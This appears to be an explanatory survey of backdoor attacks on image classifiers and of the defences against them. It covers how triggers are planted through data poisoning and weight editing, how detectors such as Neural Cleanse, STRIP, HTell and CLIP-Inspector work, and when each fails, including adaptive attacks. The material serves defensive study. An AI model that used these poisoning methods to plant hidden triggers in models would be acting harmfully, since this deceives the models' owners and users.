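# White-box and black-box backdoor defences: access, stability and fair comparison

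## Backdoors, defences and how they are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. The term comes from software security, where a backdoor is secret code that lets an attacker into a system. Researchers first demonstrated the equivalent in neural networks in 2017, mostly in image classifiers, and have since proposed many defences. White-box defences read the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its gradients (how its output shifts when an input or a weight changes) or its activations (the signals passing between its layers). Black-box defences only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs.

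### How a backdoor gets in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, backdoored a network that classified US traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied stop-sign images from the training set, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the original and altered images together. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a model trained only on the original images, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

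Why does one network learn both lessons so easily? Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ measures how far a prediction is from its label, $y$ is the true label, $\tilde{x}$ is an image with the trigger and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The yellow square hardly ever occurs in clean images, so the two parts seldom conflict and training can make both small. Ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor because the owner's test images contain no trigger.

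Data poisoning is the backdoor method that requires the least from the attacker. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set. They added 57 images of faces wearing a certain pair of sunglasses to a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images. The trained system then identified more than 90% of the test faces wearing those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen.

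An attacker has more freedom when they run the training, as happens when a customer outsources it or downloads a finished model. They can then alter the labels, the learning rate or even the loss function, or edit the weights directly. In the traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. They then retrained the model's last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The edit lowered accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

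### Poisoning rates, labels and triggers

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger, so 25 poisoned images among 50,000 give a rate of 0.05%. The sunglasses attack worked at a rate of about 0.01%, while some other published attacks poison as much as 20% of the data.

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images carry wrong labels. Anyone who looks through the data can spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a clean-label alternative. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every poisoned image keeps a label that looks right to a person.

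Correct labels make clean-label attacks stealthier but also less effective. A network can learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the bird itself, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues addressed this by making the poisoned images harder to classify, which makes the model rely more on the trigger. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in effectiveness on a small image dataset at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The patch attack from *BadNets* succeeded on 88.12% of triggered images when the poisoned training images had dirty labels, and on 2.60% when they had clean ones. The size of the target class also limits the poisoning rate of a clean-label attack. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, poisoning every image of the target class gives a rate of only 1%.

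A fixed trigger, like the yellow square, is the same for every input. An input-specific trigger changes with the image, so it is harder to find by searching for one common pattern.

### The standard test attacks

Four attacks are common in tests of defences. BadNets is the patch attack just described, and its simplest trigger is a few bright pixels in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit.

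Blended, an attack from Chen and colleagues, faintly mixes a whole picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or a square of random noise, into the input. If $k$ is the trigger picture and $x$ the original image, the poisoned image is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. The attacker keeps $\alpha$ small in the training data, which people may inspect, and raises it during the attack, because a larger $\alpha$ makes the attack succeed more often.

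*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly rather than adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran shift a coarse grid of points at random, smooth the shifts over the whole image, and use that same warp throughout the attack. At first the network learned small pixel artefacts of the warping, which an existing defence could detect. They therefore gave some other training images different warps with correct labels, so that the network had to learn the exact warp. This requires control of the training. On the same small-image dataset, the model sent 99.55% of warped images to the target class and still classified 94.15% of clean images correctly.

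Narcissus is the clean-label attack of the four. Zeng and colleagues train a stand-in model and use it to compute a faint pattern that makes images of the target class look even more typical of that class. They add the pattern to a few training images without changing their labels. When attacking, they apply a stronger version of the pattern, for example three times as strong. With 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, the attack succeeded 97.36% of the time.

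Benchmarks and reviews do not always classify these attacks as their inventors would. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies WaNet as input-specific, although its warp is fixed and only the effect on the pixels varies. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, also classifies Narcissus as input-specific, although that attack uses one pattern per target class. Interpreting results grouped "by trigger type" therefore requires checking which attacks are in each group.

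### What a defence can do

A defender can examine the model or the inputs, and in either case can raise an alarm or attempt a cure.

Model-level detection judges whether a model as a whole contains a backdoor, normally after training and before anyone uses the model. Neural Cleanse, an early example, searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign images to each class, and flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small patch. Repair happens at the same stage but changes the model's weights. Fine-Pruning, for instance, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, since the backdoor may be using them. Guo and colleagues point out that a cautious owner can also repair a model without first testing it for a backdoor, provided the repair does little harm to its normal performance.

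Input-level detection checks inputs one at a time while the model is in service. *TED++* (2025) likens it to a firewall. In STRIP, a widely used method, the defender disturbs the incoming image in several ways and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction for an ordinary image soon does, while a strong trigger keeps forcing the same one. Purification also happens at this point, but instead of refusing a suspicious input, it tries to remove the trigger and still give the user a useful answer. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) gives the example of Februus, which cuts out the suspicious region of an image and fills the hole with plausible content before classification. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also distinguishes methods that identify suspicious inputs from methods that restore the correct prediction.

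*TimeGuard* (2026) sets out four stages of defence: cleaning the training data, training in a resistant way, repairing the model and screening live inputs. The first two are open only to defenders who control the data or the training, so a person who has downloaded a finished model cannot use them. Stage names vary between papers. Abad and colleagues use "post-training" for everything done once the model exists, including screening live inputs, and nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed fall into this category.

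### The basic scores

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes. The tester excludes the 100 images in the target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success even without a backdoor, and puts the trigger on the other 900. If the model assigns 873 of them to the target class, the ASR is 97%. If a repair reduces that number to 45, the ASR is 5%.

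Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If the model classifies 940 of the 1,000 clean images correctly before the repair and 920 after, CA falls from 94% to 92%. Papers need to report CA alongside ASR, because a useless model that assigns every image to the same non-target class has an ASR of zero. For clean-label attacks, Zeng and colleagues also report accuracy on the target class alone, because it contains all the poisoned examples and damage would show there first.

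The ASR after a defence also has to be compared with the ASR before it. Abad and colleagues found that, with no defence, Narcissus succeeded 83.96% of the time on one dataset and 0.07% on another with the same type of network. A low ASR on the second dataset is therefore not evidence that a defence works. The definition of success can also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the model gave the target class a probability above 0.85.

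Detectors need different metrics. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. If a detector flags 90 of 100 triggered inputs and 50 of 1,000 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. For model-level detection the cases are whole models, which take a lot of computation to produce. Abad and colleagues poisoned only ten models for their detection test, so detecting one more would raise the true positive rate by ten percentage points.

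Both rates depend on where the tester sets the alarm threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is about 0.89. An operator still has to choose a threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can raise too many false alarms at the one chosen. Putting these scores on one scale with ASR and CA is a separate problem.

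### Datasets and model types

MNIST has 60,000 small grey training images of handwritten digits, and almost any network does well on it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images, each 32 pixels square, of everyday objects in ten classes. The *Narcissus* and *WaNet* figures above come from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is the closest of the four to the images a working system handles.

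Most tests use convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect edges and colours first, then larger shapes. The most common family is ResNet, which adds shortcuts that let signals skip layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other from the first layer, so a defence tuned to the local filters of a convolutional network may not work on it.

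### The question between the two families

Should a defender who could use either kind of defence prefer one that looks inside the model, or one that only queries it?

One view is that white-box defences have the advantage because they can observe directly what a defence with access only to outputs has to infer. A backdoor must be stored somewhere in the weights, and the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign model were easy to see in the activations.

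People who care about deployment argue that much of the access white-box defences need is unavailable in practice. Abad and colleagues note that customers who rely on closed models from an online service cannot inspect the models and have to use them as they are. These customers cannot run even the best white-box defence, so a somewhat weaker one that needs only inputs and outputs is more useful to them.

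A more sceptical view is that the ranking depends more on the test setup than on the family of defence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that most backdoor defences were designed for convolutional image classifiers and fixed triggers. If a method's lead disappears when the tester switches to a vision transformer, a larger dataset or a trigger that warps the image, the lead came from the test setup and gives a defender with a different model little reason to choose either family.

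## What access each defence needs

A defender can't tell from the labels "white-box" and "black-box" alone which defences they can run. For example, one "black-box" defence may need 40 trusted images of every class, while another needs none but runs a large image generator beside the model. A defence may need some combination of at least eleven separate resources: the model's weights, its gradients, its activations, class probabilities rather than just predicted labels, enough queries to the model, clean data, poisoned examples, reference models, the training data, control of the training, and pretrained models from elsewhere.

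### The resources behind the labels

A defender who has access to one of weights, gradients and activations usually has access to all three, because anyone with the model file can read the weights and compute the rest. But defences use them differently. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) uses gradients to search for trigger patches. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) multiplies some of the weights and checks whether the model stays confident about an input, so the defender must be able to run altered copies of the model. If a hosting service let customers compute gradients but not edit weights, they could use Neural Cleanse but not IBD-PSC.

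A defender without the model file depends on what the model returns. Hard-label access gives only the predicted class, while soft-label access also gives the probability of each class. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mixes each input with others and scores the predictions by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. This score can't be computed if the interface returns only a label such as "stop sign". *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a detector for speech models, also mixes each input with others, but it counts how often the predicted label changes, which requires only labels. Detecting backdoors by mixing inputs therefore requires probabilities only if the scoring method uses them.

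Queries take time and, on a paid service, cost money. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies an image's pixel values by, for example, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and checks whether the label stays the same. With these multipliers it needs six queries per image, including one for the original. STEP tests 26 altered versions of each recording, so it needs 27. For a service with a million inputs a day, that means six million queries with SCALE-UP and 27 million with STEP. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) judges a whole model, so its queries are needed once per model rather than once per input. It has access only to hard labels, so it estimates gradients by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the results.

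Defences differ in the clean data they need. AEVA uses 40 clean images per class, or 400 for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for CIFAR-100. Wang, in slides on *Neural Cleanse*, assumes access to a set of correctly labelled samples. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection, none of which belong to the classes under examination. SCALE-UP has one version that uses a few clean images per class and another that uses none. Many defences go further and require clean examples from the model's actual training set, which people who download a model from a public repository seldom have. Abad and colleagues object to this requirement and consider fresh samples of the same kind a more realistic assumption.

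Poisoned examples are even harder to obtain, since a defender who had some would already know a lot about the attack. Abad and colleagues found that defences applied before training often rely on poisoned examples, and point out that the defender would need examples of every potential attack.

Some defences also need reference models, which are separate models that the defender knows to be clean or backdoored and uses to tune a detector. Guo and colleagues chose AEVA's alarm threshold using a held-out group of infected and clean models, but they do not list those models among the defender's resources. A later user could copy the threshold, but would have to trust that it suits a new model.

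*Beyond Small Patches* proposes TRIM, a defence that needs no clean data and no reference models. TRIM cuts an image into regions, redraws them one at a time and checks whether the label changes. It relies on external pretrained models: Segment Anything to outline objects, a ResNet-18 to summarise each region and, for larger images, Stable Diffusion to fill the gap with plausible content. Segmentation takes 0.53 seconds and about 7 GB of graphics memory per image, and redrawing one region with Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds and 4.85 GB. Lighter substitutes do either job in about 0.02 seconds. TRIM's defender has to trust the pretrained models, because they supply the knowledge of ordinary inputs that other defenders get from clean data.

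Whoever builds a model normally has the training data and controls the training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a defence for developers whose training data come from untrusted sources. The defence groups the training examples by the activations they produce, so it needs access to the model's internals and the complete training set, including the poisoned examples.

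### Where papers draw the lines

Abad and colleagues have the strictest definition of white-box access. The defender must know the model's architecture and weights, the training procedure and its settings, and the training data, but need not know whether the data are poisoned. They use "black-box" in its usual sense and call everything in between grey-box. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore has only grey-box access, because the developer kept the training data.

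In the STEP paper, Wang and colleagues also count training data as part of white-box access, but they use "grey-box" only for a defender who has the model's internals without the data. Under Abad and colleagues' definition, a company that supplies the training data but never sees the resulting weights has grey-box access. That company fits none of the three categories in the STEP paper.

*Beyond Small Patches* draws the boundaries between white-box, grey-box and black-box access differently. It defines white-box access as full access to the parameters and "potentially" to the training data, so someone who downloads an open-weight model counts as a white-box defender. A defender needs only some validation data or a surrogate model (a stand-in for the suspect model) to count as grey-box.

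Where the border between black-box and grey-box is drawn affects how several defences are classified. STEP requires clean reference recordings and AEVA requires clean images, yet both papers describe their setting as black-box. Under the definition in *Beyond Small Patches*, both would be grey-box, and SCALE-UP would change category depending on which version the defender ran. Abad and colleagues instead assume that every defender, including a black-box one, has a clean holdout set, meaning trusted examples that the model never trained on. This is reasonable for a study that has to run many defences and measure clean accuracy for each, but it means a method gets no credit for working without clean data. The method proposed in *Beyond Small Patches*, which uses the narrower definition, has that advantage.

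Researchers also disagree about individual methods. Hou and colleagues describe the setting of their method, IBD-PSC, as white-box, while Wang and colleagues list it as grey-box. Wang and colleagues also mark it as needing only hard labels, although it averages confidence scores across several altered copies of the model. The SCALE-UP paper defines white-box defences as those that need the model's source files, but it includes methods that intervene during training, which can't be applied to a finished model. The AEVA paper rejects the "black-box" in the title of an earlier detector, DeepInspect, because DeepInspect needs the model's parameters to train a separate generator. A claim to beat "all black-box baselines" therefore means little unless the reader knows which methods were included and what access each one needed.

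### Access and task

Access is also separate from the task. Both model-level and input-level detection exist in a version that uses the model's internals and a version that only sends queries:

| | Judges a whole model | Judges one input |
|---|---|---|
| Only queries the model | AEVA | SCALE-UP |
| Uses the model's internals | Neural Cleanse | IBD-PSC |

Comparing Neural Cleanse with SCALE-UP would change both the access and the task, so it would not show the effect of access alone. Comparing Neural Cleanse with AEVA, or IBD-PSC with SCALE-UP, comes closer to isolating that effect, although the defences in each pair still have different data requirements.

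The task also determines when the defence runs. A model-level detector runs once and may take hours, while an input-level detector runs on every input while users wait for the answer. Jindal and colleagues exclude input-level methods because their customer must decide whether to accept a model before it goes into service.

Repair appears only in the lower row because changing a model's weights requires access to them. Purification is possible in the upper row, as in TRIM. Activation Clustering is not in the grid because it evaluates training examples.

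### HTell: the model file without data or gradients

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes HTell, a model-level detector that doesn't fit neatly into either the white-box or black-box category. An image classifier has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into class scores. HTell sends random features straight into the head. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the region of feature space that the head assigns to the attacker's target class, because the trigger has to override whatever else the image shows. The head should therefore assign random features to that class unusually often.

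For most architectures, HTell computes the average probability of each class $i$ over $N$ random feature vectors:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the probability the head assigns to class $i$ for vector $n$. The averages add up to 1, so a balanced head with ten classes would average 0.1 for each class. A class that averaged 0.6 would have six times its share. HTell flags the model when the largest average exceeds a threshold, and it reports that class as the likely target.

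The random numbers have to resemble the features the head normally receives. HTell therefore first passes a small batch of noise images through the backbone and records the range of the features that come out. If these features are never negative, it usually draws its random features evenly between 0 and 1. If they can be negative, it draws them from a bell curve centred on zero.

In a test on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics card. Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for one vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

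Yu and colleagues describe a defender who queries the head without access to its parameters or gradients. In practice, this defender needs the model file rather than just black-box access, because a service that accepts images offers no way to send features to the head.

HTell is also only partly "data-free". It inspects a new model without data, but Yu and colleagues needed data to train the 85 clean and 485 backdoored reference models they used to choose the type of noise, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. They used the same toolkit for the reference models and the main test models, so the reported accuracy applies best to a suspect model that resembles the references. Lower poisoning rates also made detection harder in some networks. With ResNet-50, HTell caught all 16 backdoored models at a poisoning rate of 10% and 13 at 1%.

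### Ten defences compared

The table sets out what each defence needs. The query counts include the original input.

| Defence | Judges | Access to the model | Data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Training examples | Activations | The training set itself | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Whole model | Gradients | Correctly labelled samples | – |
| CLIP-Inspector | Whole model | Gradients | About 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated images | List of possible target classes |
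| HTell | Whole model | Entry to the head, class scores | None for inspection | 570 reference models |
| AEVA | Whole model | Labels, many queries | 40 clean images per class | Reference models for the threshold |
| IBD-PSC | One input | Editable weights, probabilities | A few clean samples | – |
| STRIP | One input | Probabilities | Clean samples to mix in | – |
| SCALE-UP | One input | Labels, about 6 queries | None, or a few clean images per class | – |
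| STEP | One recording | Labels, 27 queries | Clean recordings | – |
| TRIM | One input, which it also purifies | Labels, a query per region checked | None | Pretrained segmentation, encoding and inpainting models |

SCALE-UP without clean data needs the least access, but it still needs a detection threshold. A defender with no clean inputs cannot measure the false positive rate at a given threshold. STEP's defender can, because they have clean recordings, which they also use to set the threshold at a chosen false positive rate. Some clean data may therefore be useful even for a method that can run without it.

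### Which defender has what

A person who downloads an open-weight model has its weights, gradients and activations, and can run as many queries as their computer allows. They lack the training data, so they cannot use Activation Clustering. They can use each of the other nine defences if it suits the type of model and they can find any data or reference models it needs. This includes the black-box defences, which use only the model's outputs. Limited computing power can still be a constraint. Hou and colleagues designed IBD-PSC for a defender who has full access to a downloaded model but lacks the resources to repair it, and so screens its inputs instead.

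Customers who send inputs to a model on someone else's computers through an API have far less access. The STEP paper (Wang et al.) describes hard labels, meaning the predicted class without probabilities, as the standard output of most commercial prediction services. The AEVA paper (Guo et al.) makes the same assumption for cloud services and for models inside safety-critical devices, whose owners may have the hardware but be unable to read the weights. Users with this little access can't run Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector, HTell or IBD-PSC, and they can't run STRIP if the service returns no probabilities.

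The choice among the remaining methods may depend on how many queries each one needs. With settings close to its defaults, TRIM examines about four regions in a CIFAR-10 image and about 50 in a larger photograph. It stores the results for regions it has checked, and after 1,000 photographs only about 28% of regions still needed redrawing. The company that runs the service has the weights and can use any method, so a model that is black-box to customers can be white-box to its provider.

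Some customers send their own data to a closed service, such as OpenAI's, for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They can clean their data before uploading it, but afterwards they have the same access to the model as any other API customer.

Outsourced training can leave the customer with much more access. Jindal and colleagues consider an organisation that sends its data to a training company and receives a tuned version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The training company may have planted a backdoor while otherwise following the agreed procedure. The customer has the weights and its own copy of the data but did not control the training. Inspecting that copy would not help, because the training company would have added any poison after receiving the data. Jindal and colleagues propose that the customer give the model to an independent security firm, which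 uses gradients and the 1,000 unrelated photographs to search for triggers. Their method classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The arrangement also suits customers who have the weights but lack the expertise to examine them.

A developer who trains a model in-house can have every resource on the list except certainty that some of the data are clean. If all the data came from the same untrusted websites, a holdout set taken from them may contain the trigger too. Activation Clustering suits this developer because it starts from the suspect training set. To use a method that needs clean examples, the developer would have to collect some from another source or check a small set by hand, though a hand-checked set can still contain poisoned examples from a clean-label attack.

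## The case for defences that look inside the model

The case for white-box defences is that a defender with access to a model's internals can find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger, and can then remove it.

### What queries can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument for access to a model's internals in external audits, in which outside examiners check an AI system for risks. It lists backdoors among the failures that black-box tests do not reliably find, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and an attacker can pick a trigger that nobody would guess.

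Even a simple trigger is hard to find by guessing. Suppose it is a patch of 4 × 4 black or white pixels somewhere in a CIFAR-10 image. There are 65,536 such patches and 841 places to put each one, which makes about 55 million candidates even without colour. Gradients make the search much shorter. One backward pass through the network shows how a small change to each of the image's 3,072 colour values would affect the score of a chosen class. An auditor who changed one value at a time would need more than 3,000 queries to estimate the same effects. Casper and colleagues therefore regard many black-box attack algorithms as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

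Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals can support a stronger conclusion than queries alone. Queries can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions, a finite number of them can't prove that there is none. An auditor who understands the model's internal computation can at least gather evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues also suggest that some hidden failures, including backdoors, may be easier to find by disturbing the activations directly instead of the input.

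Jindal and colleagues' work on CLIP gives an example of internal evidence. In a backdoored model, the representations of triggered and clean images largely overlapped, but the signals from a small network later in the model formed a tight cluster whenever the trigger was present. They had the trigger and could reproduce this pattern at will, whereas a defender would first have to find the trigger.

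*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* surveys auditing as a whole and does not compare backdoor detectors with each other. Casper and colleagues concede that tools for interpreting models are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. They point out that a company unwilling to release its weights could still let auditors run white-box tests through a special interface, or on its own premises, without letting them copy the model. Customers who only use the model through an API could then benefit from a white-box inspection.

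### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse uses gradients to test a model for backdoors. It assumes that if a model has a backdoor, a small change can make it classify images from every other class as the attacker's target class. In a clean model, getting all images classified as one class should take a much larger change.

The defender searches for the smallest such change for each class in turn. A candidate trigger has two parts. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave the image alone) to 1 (replace the pixel completely), and the pattern $\Delta$ gives the replacement colours. The altered image is

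$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

The search starts from some mask and pattern and uses gradients to adjust both, over a set of clean images, so as to minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to the class under test, $y_t$. The second term penalises the mask's size, $|m|$, which is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. Without this penalty, the search could paste a whole picture of that class over every image. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, adjust it during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

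The defender now has one mask size per class and checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose a model with ten classes gives these sizes: 15, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median is 71. The distances from the median are 56, 11, 7, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 14, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 7. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. For the class with size 15, the index is 56 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 5.4. The class with the next smallest mask has an index of about 1.1. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2, so it would report a backdoor with the first class as its target.

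In the original tests, published in 2019, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all six clean ones had an index below 2. The search also recovered triggers close to the real ones in models with BadNets patches. For a traffic-sign model with a patch of size 16, it found one of size 14.71 in the same place. For a face-recognition model whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, but Neural Cleanse found one of size 311 in another part of the image that worked just as well. Inversion therefore finds a trigger that the model responds to, which may not be the one the attacker uses.

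### When the backdoor is not a small patch

The outlier test fails if the target class needs a mask about as large as those of other classes. In the example above, a trigger of size 55 instead of 15 would score only 1.5 and escape detection. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in the traffic-sign model once the patch grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. The test can also fail when many classes are backdoored, because small masks are no longer unusual. It became unreliable with more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs infected. The searches still found the right triggers, so a cautious owner could skip the test and repair every class. When Wang and colleagues did this to a model with all 43 classes infected, the average ASR fell to 2.83%.

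An attacker can also make a trigger that works only on some classes, such as one that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but doesn't affect other signs. In that case, no single small mask works on every image. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but with ten classes this takes 90 searches instead of ten.

WaNet poses a more basic problem for methods that look for patches, because it warps the image instead of adding a patch. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports a search over every pair of classes in CIFAR-10 models. The search found small triggers for both clean and backdoored pairs, so the outlier test could not tell them apart. False alarms can also come from the model's ordinary weaknesses. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed CIFAR-10 trigger that resembled an aeroplane and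 made the model answer "airplane", even though nobody had poisoned that class. The paper also notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was meant to find.

In response, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, moved the search for triggers from pixels to the model's internal features, because a trigger such as a change of artistic style has no fixed pattern of pixels. *Pick your Poison* proposes repairing a copy of the model and using that copy to guide the search. A genuine backdoor trigger should stop working on the repaired copy, while a picture of an aeroplane should still be recognised as an aeroplane.

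### CLIP-Inspector: a search for faint triggers

CLIP-Inspector (Jindal et al., 2026) keeps the class-by-class search but drops the assumption that triggers are small patches. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class whose text description matches it most closely. In the form of prompt tuning that Jindal et al. study, the training company leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged and trains only a small extra network that adjusts the descriptions to suit each image. An attacker can hide a backdoor in that network, where methods that look for damaged encoders will miss it.

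For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint pattern $\delta$ to add to every image. It has no penalty on the number of pixels. Instead, it limits the change in each colour value to 4 on a scale of 255, so the pattern can cover the whole image but remains almost invisible. The search minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

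Here $D$ is the set of unrelated photographs and $l_c$ is the similarity between an image and the description of class $c$. The bracketed term is class $c$'s lead over its closest rival. If class $c$ scores 0.20 and the rival 0.30, the lead is −0.10, and the search adjusts the pattern to make the lead positive. One pass through 1,000 photographs, in 32 steps, is enough.

CLIP-Inspector then gives each class a score that rises with the pattern's success rate on other photographs and falls with the average loss during the search. It flags the model if any class scores more than two standard deviations above the average. In one backdoored model for recognising everyday objects, the target class's pattern succeeded on 94.74% of images, 66 percentage points more than the next most successful pattern. In the clean version of that model, the pattern for the same class succeeded on 7.51%.

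The full test covered ten datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each. CLIP-Inspector had an AUROC of 0.973, against 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a later inversion method. It scanned 50 classes in under an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours. Its accuracy was 94%, but a detector that flagged every model would have scored 80%. CLIP-Inspector caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones, though ten clean models are too few to measure a false positive rate well. Jindal and colleagues also ensured that the true target was among the candidate classes. A customer with a thousand classes would have to search all of them or risk leaving out the target.

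None of the four attacks used a solid patch, so the poor result for Neural Cleanse is weak evidence about how well it finds them. In these tests, where the patch assumption did not hold, Neural Cleanse could make a working trigger for nearly every class, clean or not. Wrong settings can also cause poor detection with Neural Cleanse, which is another reason to be careful with low scores from re-tests.

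The results on WaNet give some support to the new design. CLIP-Inspector identified the target class in eight of the ten WaNet models, although it searches for an added pattern and WaNet warps the image instead. An inversion method may therefore work without assuming the correct form of trigger, as long as some pattern within its search limits exploits the same shortcut.

The method still depends on photographs and on a model that separates its classes well. Reducing the number of photographs from 1,000 to 100 lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 95% to 60%. The three wrong verdicts involved aircraft types, textures and satellite images, which were hard for the models to classify. Jindal and colleagues have not tested semantic triggers, where an ordinary feature of the scene activates the backdoor.

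The CLIP-Inspector paper also tests an attacker who knows the method. This attacker trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger and to classify images with slightly altered triggers correctly, which should make the backdoor harder to find. CLIP-Inspector still found it in eight of ten models. The training also weakened the attack, lowering its average success rate from 99% to 64%.

### Reading the weights without running the model

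Inversion requires a separate search for every class. Weight analysis is much faster because it treats the weights as data and never runs the model on an input.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the final layer of an image classifier. That layer computes the score of each class $i$ from the image's features $f(x)$ as $z_i = w_i^\top f(x) + b_i$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. Suppose training includes a poisoned image $\hat{x}$ with the target label $t$. The gradient of the loss for the target's weights is

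$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,f(\hat{x})$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $t$. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. If $p_t$ is 0.1, the features are (2, 0, 1) and the step size is 0.1, the weights change by (0.18, 0, 0.09). Many such steps can leave the target class with larger weights than the others.

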